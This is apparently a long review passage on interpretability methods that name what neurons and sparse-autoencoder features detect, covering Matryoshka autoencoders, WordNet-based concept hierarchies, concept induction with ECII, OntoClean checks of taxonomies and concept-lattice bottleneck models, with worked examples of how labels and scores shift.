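On artificial data with a known tree of concepts, a standard autoencoder's parent features stopped firing when their child features fired, while the Matryoshka version recovered the original concepts almost exactly. On Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues report that Matryoshka autoencoders showed less absorption than standard ones and worked better for detecting or removing a concept, but reconstructed the activations slightly less accurately. Matryoshka autoencoders also tended to hold steady or improve on these tasks as they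 grew, whereas other designs often got worse.

However, features enter the smallest dictionary because they reduce reconstruction error, not because they rank high in a human taxonomy. This favors frequent and strongly represented concepts, so a common specific word could come before a rare general category. Nested training also doesn't ensure that the same useful features reappear in another training run or at another level of sparsity, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out.

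Other designs build a hierarchy into the autoencoder itself, as in Muchane and colleagues' *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025), *Tree SAE* (2026) and *From Atoms to Trees* (2026). The last arranges features in a "forest" of several trees. A strict tree gives each feature only one parent. This works for "dog" and "animal", but the "tw" tokens fall under both t and w, and the "st" feature overlaps with "starts with s" without falling entirely within it. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend autoencoders organised as lattices or more general graphs, in which a feature can have several parents.

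## Explaining neurons with a class hierarchy

Most searches for a rule treat the vocabulary as a flat list, in which "dog" is no closer to "animal" than to "sink". Researchers can supply these relations by giving the program a taxonomy. One approach uses the taxonomy to make masks for parent categories, then chooses among them using the usual scores. Another gives the taxonomy to a logical reasoner, which looks for a class that contains the pictures that activate a neuron and excludes the others.

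### A parent's mask from its children

In *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Massidda and Bacciu (2022) matched each object label in Broden with an entry in WordNet, which groups nouns under broader categories. They gave every parent category a mask that combines the masks of its children. A dog's pixels therefore also count as "canine", "carnivore" and "animal", even if no annotator used those words. This raised the number of object concepts from 672 to 1,177 and restored the nesting that Broden loses when each pixel carries only one object label.

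Their example is a small tree in which cats are felines, dogs are canines, and both are carnivores and therefore animals. To see how the scores behave, suppose a neuron fires on 100 pixels. Dogs cover 200 pixels, and the neuron fires on 40 of them. Cats cover 100 pixels, and it fires on 30 of them. The remaining 30 pixels it fires on show neither.

| Concepts | Pixels in the mask | IoU | Share of the mask where the neuron fires |
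|---|---|---|---|
| cat, feline | 100 | 0.18 | **0.30** |
| dog, canine | 200 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| carnivore, animal | 300 | **0.21** | 0.23 |

With single labels from a flat vocabulary, the label with the highest IoU would have been "cat". With the hierarchy, it is "carnivore" or "animal". The rule "cat OR dog" has the same mask, and any search that allows OR could already find it, but the parent label makes the rule shorter. The eight-label list for sports grounds would shrink similarly only if Broden counts those labels as objects, because Massidda and Bacciu left out scene labels.

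The shorter name, "animal", is also broader. The data contain no labelled horses, yet "animal" implies that the neuron responds to them and "cat OR dog" implies that it doesn't. No score can distinguish "carnivore" from "animal" either, because the tree's six concepts have only three different masks.

Labelling some horses would settle whether "animal" or "carnivore" fits the neuron better. If horses cover 100 pixels and the neuron doesn't fire on any of them, the score for "animal" drops to 0.16 while "carnivore" stays at 0.21. If the 30 unexplained pixels turn out to be horses, "animal" rises to 0.25 and overtakes "carnivore". A parent concept's mask covers only its annotated children, so the best level of the hierarchy can change with the annotation even when the neuron stays the same.

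### House or bandstand?

Massidda and Bacciu compared IoU with the measure in the last column, which they call recall because they treat the neuron as a detector of the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues tested the same measure under the name precision, and it favoured narrow labels. The name "firing share" avoids confusion between the two terms.

The two measures gave entirely different lists for unit 196 in the last block of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes:

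| Rank | By IoU | Score | By firing share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | house | 0.098 | bandstand | 0.631 |
| 2 | shelter | 0.035 | pavilion | 0.568 |
| 3 | building | 0.031 | shed | 0.469 |
| 4 | roof | 0.025 | greenhouse | 0.403 |
| 5 | hovel | 0.021 | circus tent | 0.401 |

The neuron fires on 63% of bandstand pixels, compared with 0.5% of pixels in general, so bandstands clearly activate it. But they account for no more than about 2% of its firing, because "bandstand" is not among the top five by IoU and its IoU is therefore at most about 0.021. A similar calculation shows that houses account for at least 11%. A reader given only the label "bandstand" would misjudge nearly everything that activates the neuron, while a reader given only "house" would miss its strong response to sheds and pavilions.

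Massidda and Bacciu prefer the firing share for neurons that respond to several unrelated things, because IoU hides the minor ones. This use is reasonable as long as nobody reads the top label as a summary of the neuron.

The taxonomy can't correct the preference for narrow labels. If the children's masks do not overlap, a parent's firing share is the average of its children's shares, weighted by their size. For example, "animal" has a share of 0.23, between "dog" at 0.20 and "cat" at 0.30. A parent's share therefore never exceeds its highest child's, so adding parents to the vocabulary can't change which label ranks first. Under IoU, a parent can rank first, but the size ceiling and the low threshold for adding weakly related pixels still apply to it.

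### More concepts, and groups of neurons

In AlexNet, more than half of the concepts that passed the IoU cut-off were parents without annotations of their own. Such parents make up only about 43% of the vocabulary, so they passed more often than the original labels. This may be weak evidence of what the neurons learned, because many objects are so rare that their masks are too small to reach the cut-off, while a parent combines several of them into a mask that is large enough. Parents with the same mask also pass together. If the only canines in a dataset are dogs, a neuron that detects dogs adds both "dog" and "canine" to the count.

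Massidda and Bacciu also used WordNet to group neurons across layers into "circuits", linking neurons whose concepts are close in meaning. One circuit in AlexNet had 27 neurons for six clothing concepts, including "shirt" and "sweater". Switching it off lowered the network's top-5 accuracy by 8 percentage points for clothing stores, 6 for gift shops and 5 for dressing rooms. Switching off only the neurons for "jersey" lowered it by 5 points each for clothing stores and gift shops.

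The comparison favours the circuit partly because the circuit contains more neurons. Removing 27 neurons at random would have been a fairer control. The damage was concentrated in a few scenes, most of them connected with clothes, which is more informative than the comparison.

### Searching two million classes

Concept induction starts from examples rather than masks. A program receives positive examples, negative examples and an ontology, and looks for a logical expression that fits the positives but not the negatives. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, applied it to a network that recognises ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets. They examined its last hidden layer, where each of the 64 neurons gives one number per image. For neuron 1, the procedure ran as follows:

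1. They ran 1,370 images through the network and found the neuron's highest activation, 10.90.
2. Images with at least 80% of that value (8.72) became positives, and images with at most 20% (2.18) became negatives. They ignored the images in between.
3. They took the objects that annotators had marked in each image and linked each one to the class of the same name in a hierarchy of about 2 million classes derived from Wikipedia.
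4. A program called ECII searched for the expression with the best coverage, which is the number of positives that fit plus the number of negatives that do not, divided by the number of examples. It returned "crosswalk", with a coverage of 0.994.

Sarker and Hitzler (2018), in *Efficient Concept Induction for Description Logics*, designed ECII because a single run of an older program, DL-Learner, could take more than two hours on data of this kind. DL-Learner calls a logical reasoner for every candidate expression, whereas ECII calls it once, to find all the classes each object belongs to, and then uses only set operations. ECII combines classes with AND, OR and NOT, and chooses the shorter of two expressions that score equally. It may miss the best expression because it examines only a limited selection.

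High coverage is weaker evidence for a label when negatives far outnumber positives. With 10 positives and 990 negatives, an expression that fits no image has a coverage of 0.99. Fourteen of the 64 neurons never fired, and the best labels for the other 50 all had a coverage above 0.96. Neuron 60's label, "paper towels AND jar", had a coverage of 0.999, but when Dalal and colleagues showed the network 87 new pictures for that label, none activated the neuron.

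### The negatives set the level

The reasoner can move up the hierarchy from "dog" to "animal", but the negative examples determine how far. Suppose the positive examples are one picture of a dog and one of a cat. The table shows how the coverage of three expressions changes with the negative examples.

| Negative pictures | animal | carnivore | dog OR cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| car, horse | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
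| car, horse, fox | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1 |

When a car is the only thing to exclude, "animal" and "carnivore" are tied. Adding a horse to the dataset rules out "animal", and then adding a fox rules out "carnivore". The neuron responds to dogs and cats in the same way in all three rows, so the explanation's level in the hierarchy depends on which other animals are in the dataset.

ECII, Sarker and Hitzler's program, can be stricter still, because by default it deletes every class that occurs among both the positives and the negatives before searching. A single horse among hundreds of negatives would then remove "animal", and one dog in the background of a negative picture would remove "dog". In their smallest test with scene photographs, keeping the shared classes raised the program's own accuracy score from 0.74 to 1, but the run took 24 seconds instead of two.

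The gap between 20% and 80% has the opposite effect. If a neuron responds fully to dogs and half as strongly to other animals, pictures of the other animals are neither positive nor negative. "Dog" and "animal" then both have a coverage of 1. If "animal" is chosen, the description omits the neuron's preference for dogs, as can also happen in an IoU search.

General classes are hard to use with whole photographs because each photograph contains many objects. Nearly every picture of a room shows some furniture, so "furniture" fits most of the negatives as well as the positives. This probably explains why nearly all the winning labels name particular objects, such as "night table" or "soap dispenser", although the hierarchy includes far broader classes.

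### Testing the labels on new pictures

The fullest tests are in a later article by Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026), *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*. They searched Google Images for each label and collected up to 200 pictures. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of its pictures activated the neuron, and 20 of the 50 labels passed. On pictures they had set aside, 19 of the 20 neurons with confirmed labels responded significantly more strongly to their own label than to the other labels.

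A confirmed label means that the neuron fires at least a little on most pictures of the thing. The 2023 paper describes "activated" as reaching 80% of the neuron's maximum, which is 8.72 for neuron 1, and states that 91% of the held-out crosswalk pictures reached that level. But the median activation on those pictures was 4.13, so more than half of them must have fallen short. The 2026 article gives the same percentages for any activation above zero.

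This is the firing share again, with pictures in place of pixels, so the test can't expose a label that is too narrow. A neuron that responds to every road will pass with "central reservation", the strip between the two directions of a motorway. How often the neuron fires on pictures of the other labels is more informative:

| Neuron | Label | Fires on the label's pictures | Fires on other pictures |
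|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | open fireplace AND coffee table | 89% | 16% |
| 1 | crosswalk | 89% | 29% |
| 54 | skyscraper | 99% | 70% |
| 0 | building | 89% | 72% |
| 43 | central reservation | 96% | 85% |

All five labels count as confirmed. Neuron 43 responds about twice as strongly on average to pictures of central reservations as to other pictures, so its label is not arbitrary, but its firing alone is almost no evidence that a picture contains one.

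Of the 20 neurons, only neuron 0 failed the significance test, and the choice of comparison pictures made the test harder for it to pass. Those pictures came from searches for all the other labels, including "skyscraper" and "edifice", so pictures of buildings counted as evidence against the label "building". These building pictures are too few to explain the whole 72%, but the same hierarchy that supplied the label could have been used to exclude them.

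Requiring several neurons to fire together reduces the false alarms. Dalal and colleagues found four neurons that respond to skyscrapers, and all four fired on 81% of skyscraper pictures but only 13% of others. They suggest attaching such false-alarm rates to labels as error margins, and they checked the rates on 1,050 photographs from ADE20K, which supplied the original images. Many rates were lower there, but neuron 1 exceeded 40% of its maximum on 9.8% of the ADE20K pictures without a crosswalk, compared with 1.5% of the Google pictures without one. An error margin depends on the pictures used to measure it, since photographs of streets will produce more false alarms for "crosswalk" than photographs of saucepans.

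Labels with nearly equal coverage can also perform very differently on new pictures. In 2023, Dalal and colleagues also tested the second-ranked label for each neuron, and 14 of these runners-up passed both tests. For neuron 50, the top label was "night table", but only 66% of the pictures for that label activated the neuron, compared with 99% for the runner-up, "pillow".

### Night tables, dressers and bedrooms

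The 2026 article compares concept induction with two methods that use no explicit hierarchy. CLIP-Dissect uses a model trained on pictures and captions to choose a label from 20,000 common English words. GPT-4, a language model, received lists of the objects in the positive pictures and in some of the negative ones, and proposed what set the two groups apart.

| Method | Neurons with a confirmed label | Different labels among them | Neurons that also passed the significance test |
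|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 14 | 25 |

Dalal and colleagues conclude that concept induction performs best, mainly because it produced the most different labels, although GPT-4 explained more neurons. The variety of labels also depends partly on vocabulary, since "skyscraper" and "edifice AND skyscraper" count as two labels. Concept induction clearly beats CLIP-Dissect here, which labelled neuron 1 "restaurants" even though the neuron fired no more often on restaurants than on other pictures. Concept induction also lets a researcher trace each label back to the examples and classes behind it, an advantage the counts don't measure.

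For neuron 3, the three methods returned "night table", "dresser" and "bedroom", and all three labels passed. Night tables and dressers are found in bedrooms, so one photograph can support all three labels. The Wikipedia hierarchy can't connect them because it records only whether one class is a kind of another. Dalal and colleagues also linked only objects, not scenes, to the hierarchy.

The gap is most visible in four neurons that GPT-4 assigned to bathrooms. Concept induction described them as "shower stall AND cistern", "lid AND soap dispenser", "tap AND crapper", and "shower stall AND screen door". "Bathroom" is one of the ten scenes the network learned to recognise, so these object pairs may stand in for a missing label, as the list of courts and pitches did for "sports field". The tests can't confirm this, because six of the eight labels had non-target rates of roughly 40% to 70%,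 and the object pair was the more selective label for only one of the four neurons.

People also noticed that ECII's descriptions left out the scene. In a related experiment that did not involve neurons, 265 participants judged descriptions of the difference between two sets of photographs. They preferred GPT-4's descriptions to ECII's 63% of the time, and human-written descriptions to ECII's 83% of the time. For photographs of bakeries, ECII listed objects in the pictures but did not identify the scene as a bakery.

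The hierarchy may even lack relations it is meant to contain. In "edifice AND skyscraper", the first word should be redundant, because every skyscraper is an edifice. ECII chooses the shorter of two equal expressions, so it probably kept the longer one here because the hierarchy, or the links to it, did not place skyscrapers under edifices. Dalal and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that both the hierarchy and the links contain imperfections, since programs rather than people built them at this scale. A missing link makes a parent's extension too small, and a false link makes it too large, because the reasoner treats every link as true.

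The links between annotations and classes are a further source of error, because they require only that the two names be spelled the same. This works for "door", but a stretcher can be a bar that braces the legs of a chair or a bed for carrying the injured, and the spelling doesn't show which one an annotator meant. The word is just as ambiguous when the researchers search Google for new pictures. Only 52% of the new pictures for "pillar AND stretcher", the label for neuron 42, activated the neuron, which could be because the label is poor or because the pictures show the wrong thing.

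### Measured properties in place of words

Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (November 2026) avoided matching words altogether in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*. They wanted to know what networks for recognising weeds, flowers and plant diseases pick up from the background. They cut patches of 20 by 20 pixels from five fixed places in each picture, and a program then measured properties of each patch, such as the strength of its edges and the coarseness of its texture.

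These measurements replaced the Wikipedia classes. The researchers divided each measurement's range into intervals and made each interval a subclass of that measurement. A patch belongs to an interval because its value lies there, so the hierarchy contains no ambiguous words, missing annotations or incorrect parent classes. DL-Learner then searched for expressions that separate patches with high activation from those with low activation, using the same 80% and 20% limits.

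They examined four types of network at three depths, with five datasets. Of 105,000 combinations of a neuron and a family of measurements, 77,027 produced an expression, and 48,013 of those could be tested on held-out pictures. To pass, an expression had to show a significant difference in activation of at least medium size, and 13,164 (27%) did. At the 5% level, chance alone would give about 2,400 significant results, so most of these associations are probably real.

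The success rate fell from 40% in the middle layers to 27% in later layers and 12% in the deepest layers examined. Simple measurements evidently describe late neurons less well. Edges had the highest rate of any family, at 65%, but the researchers tested them only in the middle layers, so it is unclear whether edges matter more or middle layers are just easier to describe. The rate also did not track how much a network relied on backgrounds. Networks for cassava diseases relied on them heavily but had the lowest rate, at 19%.

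This hierarchy makes explanations more precise but harder to read. An expression may specify that one filter's response lies between 0.105 and 0.150, which is exact but hard to picture. The explanations also depend on the width of the intervals, as they previously depended on the choice of categories. If the intervals are too wide, patches that produce different responses in the neuron share a class. If they are too narrow, describing a neuron that simply responds more to high values takes a long list of terms joined by OR.

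One family of measurements, which captures shape and the layout of light and dark, produced 7,759 expressions, all of them "Thing". This is the most general class in the ontology, so it fits every patch. The researchers excluded these results from the tests. Like the default rule "black OR blue OR grey", "Thing" means that the search found nothing specific, but a reader is less likely to mistake it for a finding.

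## How to structure a probing vocabulary

A false link in a class hierarchy puts the wrong pixels into the parent class's mask. Ontology engineers, who build such hierarchies for databases and reasoning programs, have developed tests for finding false links. The same tests help in choosing labels whose rules readers will interpret correctly.

### Does the link really mean "is a"?

Guarino and Welty (2000), in *A Formal Ontology of Properties*, trace many confusing taxonomies to the misuse of subsumption. They describe OntoClean, their method for checking subsumption links, in *An Overview of OntoClean*. Under this method, one category is the parent of another only if every member of the second belongs to the first in every possible situation. "Bus" is therefore not a subcategory of "red", even if every bus in a dataset is red, because a blue bus is possible.

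OntoClean then compares the categories at the two ends of a link. Four notions can each expose a mistake:

| Notion | Question about a category | Wrong link | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigidity | Can a thing leave the category and still exist? | every human is a student | People who stop studying don't stop being human. |
| Identity | When do two descriptions pick out the same member? | every time interval is a duration | One to two o'clock on Tuesday and two to three on Wednesday are two intervals but one duration, an hour. |
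| Unity | Are the members wholes? | every ocean is an amount of water | An amount of water can be scattered anywhere, but an ocean can't. |
| Dependence | Does membership require something else? | every apple is food | Food requires an eater, but an apple can exist without one. |

Guarino and Welty reject the link from apple to food because of rigidity, since any apple might go uneaten. Dependence also restricts links, though their overview gives only examples of it. If every apple were food by definition, every apple would depend on whatever food depends on.

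The repairs replace "is a" with the relation the speaker meant. An interval has a duration, an ocean consists of water, and an apple can serve as food. The link between "student" and "human" only needs to be reversed, because every student is a human.

A wrong link in the concept hierarchy can sharply lower the IoU of a label that fits a neuron perfectly. Suppose a neuron fires on exactly the 100 pixels labeled "food", all of which show food on plates, so "food" has an IoU of 1. If the hierarchy then puts "apple" under "food" and the dataset has 300 pixels of apples on trees, "food" covers 400 pixels and its IoU falls to 0.25.

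Some links that OntoClean rejects don't do this kind of damage. A river is made of water but isn't a kind of water. Still, a pixel that shows the river's surface also shows water, so copying it into the "water" mask is harmless. OntoClean also removes the link from "animal" to "physical object", because an animal ceases to exist at death while its body remains. In a photograph, though, every animal pixel shows a physical object. Identity probably matters least for pixel masks, which aren't used to count individuals. The useful result for a probing vocabulary is a name for each link, such as "kind of", "part of", "made of" or "can serve as". A researcher can then decide which of these links allow pixels to be copied upwards.

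OntoClean leaves people to decide what a word means. Guarino and Welty say that its purpose is to show them the consequences of their choices. "Country", for example, fails their tests until they split it into a political entity and a region of land. An ambiguous label like "stretcher" also needs to be split into its separate meanings.

### Errors near the top of WordNet

WordNet supplied the parent categories for several of the methods described so far. Guarino and Welty demonstrate OntoClean on a small taxonomy whose links came mostly from existing ontologies, including WordNet and a 1993 version of Cyc, a large collection of common-sense knowledge. Some of its links are wrong, though the taxonomy looks reasonable at first. It puts living beings under "amount of matter", although a living being can replace its matter and remain the same being. It also puts social entities such as clubs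 under "group of people", although a bridge club and a poker club can have the same members, and animals under "agent", although no animal has to be the cause of anything. In the cleaned version, far fewer categories have more than one parent.

Gangemi, Guarino and colleagues (2003), in *Sweetening WordNet with DOLCE*, aligned WordNet's upper level with DOLCE, an ontology of very general categories. They suggest that this could make WordNet more rigorous, easier to understand and more useful in applications. Such a check can reveal errors in the hierarchy. For example, WordNet lists "person" under both "organism" and "causal agent", but the second link is wrong if being an agent is a role that people can take up and drop. In photographs where people are the only labelled agents, "person" and "causal agent" have the same mask, so a search could describe a neuron that responds to people as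 a detector of causal agents.

Leaving out the top levels of the hierarchy avoids many of these problems. When La Rosa and Gilpin used WordNet to merge related labels, they excluded about forty of its general categories, including "artefact", "whole" and "causal agency", as too abstract to be informative.

### Seven labels, before and after

An example vocabulary has seven labels: animal, dog, cat, leg, car, wheel and street. The dataset has four photographs, one each of a dog, a cat and a horse in a park, and a fourth of a car on a street. As in Broden, each pixel has at most one object label, so only the horse is labelled "animal". "Leg" and "wheel" are part labels, and "street" covers the whole fourth photograph.

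A researcher could improve this in two steps. The first changes only the labels. The researcher marks "dog" and "cat" as kinds of "animal", keeps "leg" and "wheel" as parts, and records which labels exclude each other, as "dog" and "cat" do. The second step adds four photographs: a bicycle in a hallway, a table, a car in a garage, and a dog and a cat crossing a street.

| Rule | Original labels | With "is a" links | With the new photographs too |
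|---|---|---|---|
| animal AND NOT dog | the horse | the cat and the horse | both cats and the horse |
| dog AND NOT animal | the dog | nothing | nothing |
| leg AND NOT animal | the dog's and cat's legs | nothing | the table's legs |
| wheel AND car | every wheel | every wheel | the wheels of cars |
| wheel AND NOT car | nothing | nothing | the bicycle's wheels |
| car AND NOT street | nothing | nothing | the car in the garage |
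| dog AND street | nothing | nothing | the dog crossing the street |

With the original labels, "leg AND NOT animal" picks out the legs of a dog and a cat, which readers would not guess. The links correct this, but the rule then picks out nothing until the table is added.

Seven labels allow 84 two-label rules: 21 with AND, 21 with OR, and 42 with AND NOT, where the order of the labels matters.

| Version | Fit nothing | Same mask as one of their labels | Have a mask of their own |
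|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 18 | 36 | 30 |
| With "is a" links | 19 | 38 | 27 |
| With the new photographs too | 11 | 22 | 51 |

The links make the words accurate, but by themselves they slightly reduce the number of rules that can be distinguished with the data, because they add nesting. The photographs make it possible to test the rules.

In the final version, the 33 rules without a mask of their own all follow from relations the researcher has stated. For example, a dog is an animal, a cat is not a dog, and a car has no legs. A program can forbid these rules before the search begins. In the original version, 54 rules had no mask of their own, and some of them, such as "car AND NOT street", lacked one only because no photograph showed an example. A program should flag such a rule as untested but not forbid it, because a new photograph may include an example.

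Forbidding rules is risky if a stated relation is wrong. If the researcher had entered "wheel" as a kind of car, the program would have copied the bicycle's wheels into the "car" mask and deleted "wheel AND NOT car" as impossible. Keeping "part of" separate from "kind of" prevents both mistakes, but someone has to classify each relation, and people disagree about some of them.

Marking sibling concepts as disjoint removes clauses like "cat AND NOT dog", where "NOT dog" excludes nothing. But scene labels can overlap, as when a dining room contains a ball pit, and a false exclusion would make the search skip a combination that could occur. It is safer to mark concepts as disjoint only when their meanings rule out overlap, not merely because their masks never overlap in the data.

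### Levels, ties and missing pictures

Adding parent labels shortens rules, but mask size can then determine whether a category or its subcategory has the higher IoU. One remedy is to compare labels at one level at a time. The imaginary neuron that fires on 20% of dog pixels and 5% of other animals' pixels received the label "animal", with an IoU of 0.046. At the level below, "dog" scores 0.042 and "other animals" scores 0.022. Reporting the best label at each level shows the neuron's preference for dogs, which is lost when only "animal" is reported. This method requires a separate search for each level, though, and finding a rule that mixes levels, such as "dog OR vehicle", still requires searching the whole vocabulary.

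This comparison also needs a remainder class, here "other animals", for everything in the category that has no label of its own. Without one, the researcher can compare dogs with cats but not with the unlabelled horses. A remainder class describes a neuron poorly because its members may have little in common. If it scores highest, the researcher should look at the pictures and label what is in them.

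Labels with identical masks can share one entry. If all the canines in a dataset are dogs, the search needs only "dog/canine", and the printed rule can show both names. This saves time and avoids an arbitrary choice between them. The merger has to be temporary because the masks match only while the dataset lacks wolves and other canines that aren't dogs. Adding a picture of a wolf would make the masks differ, so "canine" should not be permanently deleted from the vocabulary.

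Breaking every accidental inclusion in advance is impractical, because a vocabulary of 150 labels has 11,175 pairs, and many would need a staged or generated picture. It takes less work to run the search first and examine the rules it returns. Three labels in a rule can be present or absent in only eight combinations, so a program can list the ones that never occur in the dataset. A researcher can then look for pictures of the missing combinations that are physically possible. It would be best to use those pictures as a separate test rather than mix them into the original dataset. Fifty added pictures of cars in garages would change how much area "car" covers, and therefore its IoU, even if they had nothing to do with the neuron.

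### Masks from a segmentation model

Labels at several levels each need their own masks, and drawing these by hand takes a lot of work. La Rosa and Gilpin's open-vocabulary method instead uses a segmentation model to generate the masks from a list of words.

The structure of the list affects the masks because the model has to assign a word to every pixel. If "animal" and "cat" are on the same list, the model could assign a cat's pixels to either, depending on its training. La Rosa and Gilpin therefore recommend a separate list for each level of the hierarchy. They also add "background" and "other" to each list, to reduce the errors that occur when the list has no word for something in the picture and the model applies a wrong one. They leave those two masks out of the search.

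La Rosa and Gilpin's results give indirect evidence of how a remainder class affects rules. They tried five segmentation models on the same scene-recognising network, and only MasQCLIP included a remainder class, "background", by default. For the lowest range of activations, its rules had a mean IoU of 0.112, compared with 0.202 to 0.226 for the other four. For the highest range, its score of 0.075 was similar to the others'. La Rosa and Gilpin link the difference to default rules, the broad rules that a search returns when activations match nothing in particular. A remainder class takes away some of the pixels that these rules rely on, so the lower score does not mean the explanations are worse.

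The method's main test used a ResNet-50 trained to recognise bird species. La Rosa and Gilpin listed species, colours, shapes, body parts and more specific descriptions such as "blue bird's wing", and added the ordinary object labels from ADE20K. They compared this vocabulary with two alternatives. One used human-drawn masks, which meant probing the bird network with ADE20K's pictures of rooms and streets. The other used a segmentation model with a fixed vocabulary, in which the only relevant word was usually "bird". The table covers the highest range of activations. Its last two columns show ratings from 100 participants, who judged how many of a rule's concepts had the right level of detail and how many were relevant to the task, from 1 (none) to 5 (all).

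| Source of masks | Mean IoU | Share of firing covered | Share of the rule's area where the neuron fires | Right level of detail | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, on other pictures | 0.052 | 14% | 10% | 3.08 | 1.51 |
| Fixed vocabulary | 0.029 | 67% | 3% | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| Open vocabulary | 0.077 | 19% | 13% | 3.27 | 4.30 |

The label "bird" covers most of the firing, but it is too broad because the neurons fire on only a small part of each bird. The more detailed vocabulary corrects this. Using the wrong pictures makes the labels even less relevant. It produced labels such as "pool table" and "car" for a network that had learned to tell birds apart.

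Asking people whether a label looks right is a weak test of whether it has the right level of detail. In the ratings for detail, participants scored "bird" almost as highly as the detailed rules, even when the pictures highlighted only heads or wings. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest that people are reluctant to give the lowest mark to a label that is only slightly too broad. A one-word rule also leaves no middle option, because its only concept either fits or doesn't.

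On ADE20K, human-drawn masks and the model's masks led to similar scores but often to different labels. In the highest range of activations, the mean IoU was 0.079 with the model's masks and 0.070 with the human ones, but the rules shared only 56% of their labels. One neuron was labeled a detector of CD players with the human masks and a detector of video players with the model's.

La Rosa and Gilpin tried to reconcile such differences by merging labels under shared WordNet parents. Three rounds of merging reduced the vocabulary from 150 labels to 101 but could unify only 4% of the concepts. Another 8% were labels related by usually appearing together, such as "traffic light" and "road", rather than by category. WordNet also offered no useful common parent for "cushion" and "pillow". A taxonomy therefore explained only a small part of the disagreement between the two sets of rules.

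The segmentation model holds a score for every word at every pixel, so memory limits the length of each list. Many of these models also insert each word into a fixed phrase like "a photo of a ...", which suits objects better than patterns. Adding a word can also take pixels from any other word on its list, so a revision may change rules that seem unrelated to it.

### Training a network to follow a lattice

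Another approach is to fit the network to the vocabulary. A concept bottleneck model first predicts attributes that people have named, such as "whiskers", and then uses them to predict a class, such as "cat". Ordinarily it learns all the attributes at one layer. *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning* spreads them over several depths, in four steps:

1. Make a table with classes as rows and attributes as columns, and compute its concept lattice. Nodes near the top contain many classes that share few attributes.
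2. Measure how finely each block of the network separates the classes. To do this, sort the block's outputs into as many clusters as there are classes and count the classes in an average cluster.
3. Pair blocks with lattice levels whose nodes contain similar numbers of classes.
4. Train each chosen block to predict the attributes of its level and the group of classes that are still possible. Later blocks build on the earlier predictions, so a class that the network rules out early rarely returns.

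For example, "whiskers" and "fur" might leave dogs, cats, lions and tigers, after which "domesticated" leaves dogs and cats.

The lattices stay small enough to compute because their objects are classes and not single images:

| Dataset | Classes | Attributes | Attributes per class | Nodes | Levels | Seconds to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals with Attributes 2 | 50 | 85 | 31 | 64,315 | 26 | 37 |
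| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 700 | 16 | 915 | 10 | 2 |
| ImageNet-100 | 100 | 700 | 18 | 1,593 | 10 | 5 |

The dataset with the fewest classes and attributes has by far the largest lattice, because an animal has more than a third of the attributes on average, and different animals share them in many combinations. Experts recorded which attributes each animal has. For the other two datasets, a language model listed the important features of each class. Such a list can omit true but unremarkable features, which may explain part of the difference in lattice size.

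Assigning attributes to whole classes also hides exceptions. If the table lists "leg" as an attribute of dogs, every photograph of a dog is labeled "leg", even one where long grass hides the legs. The rule "dog → leg" then holds without exception in the training data.

Networks trained this way classified images more accurately than an ordinary bottleneck model:

| Accuracy | ImageNet-100 | Animals with Attributes 2 | CIFAR-100 |
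|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 88.3% | 90.4% | 76.6% |
| Lattice | 91.9% | 92.1% | 79.5% |
| Hierarchy written by GPT-4 | 91.5% | 92.7% | 80.4% |
| Lattice, with 1% of attributes switched off | 60.6% | 91.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4's hierarchy, with 1% switched off | 89.2% | 92.3% | 76.2% |

The third row shows that a lattice is not essential for the gain in accuracy. GPT-4 sorted the attributes from the same table into a general set and a specific set, with about the same accuracy. The paper favours the lattice because of the last two rows. If switching off attributes hardly changes accuracy, the network may be passing information about the class through its concept layer in some other way. The large falls for the lattice suggest that those networks depend on their named attributes. But 1% of 700 is only seven attributes, so a loss of about 30 points could equally mean that the networks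 are fragile. For the animals, 1% is about one attribute, which explains why little changed.

In a further test, training a network with the wrong group of classes half the time cut its accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 91.4% to 29.0%. This confirms that the groups have to be right, though incorrect labels would harm almost any training. The test didn't compare a tidy hierarchy with an untidy but accurate one.

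The staged training also helps when someone corrects the network's mistakes. If the network confuses a dog with an elephant, the fault probably lies in a general attribute, and correcting attributes at the earlier block fixed more errors than correcting them at the last one. However, the method trains the network to match the human vocabulary, so these results don't describe the neurons of an existing network.

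### What if the right words don't exist?

All these choices assume that human categories are a reasonable starting point. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and models have different concepts, so existing words can't fully describe what a model has learned. They propose inventing new ones. If they are right, tidying the vocabulary could make descriptions worse. A rule like "cradle OR bus OR fire escape" looks odd enough that a researcher would check the images again and see the vertical rails. If the rule were simplified to "man-made object", it would look reasonable and the researcher would miss the rails.

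The objection is strongest against a strict tree, where each category can have only one parent. Cleaning a taxonomy with OntoClean tends to leave categories with fewer parents, but the "tw" tokens in Gemma-2-2B needed two parents.

One reply is that researchers can add words once they notice a gap in the vocabulary. For a neuron in the scene-recognising network, La Rosa and Gilpin's first rule was the single label "trade name", with an IoU of 0.093. The pictures suggested shops and shop windows, which ADE20K doesn't label. After La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concepts, the search included them in the rule and the IoU rose. They point out that the user changes only the vocabulary and the search discards any new word that fits the neuron less well than the old ones.

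A segmentation model can supply masks for a concept that has a name but no label. If IoU rises after the new word is added, the rise is weaker evidence than it seems, because a larger vocabulary gives the search more rules to choose from. Putting the word on a separate list would at least keep the old masks unchanged, so that the scores with and without it differ only because of that word. For a concept without a name, such as a place where someone could sit within reach of a table, somebody would first have to think of a phrase to give the model.

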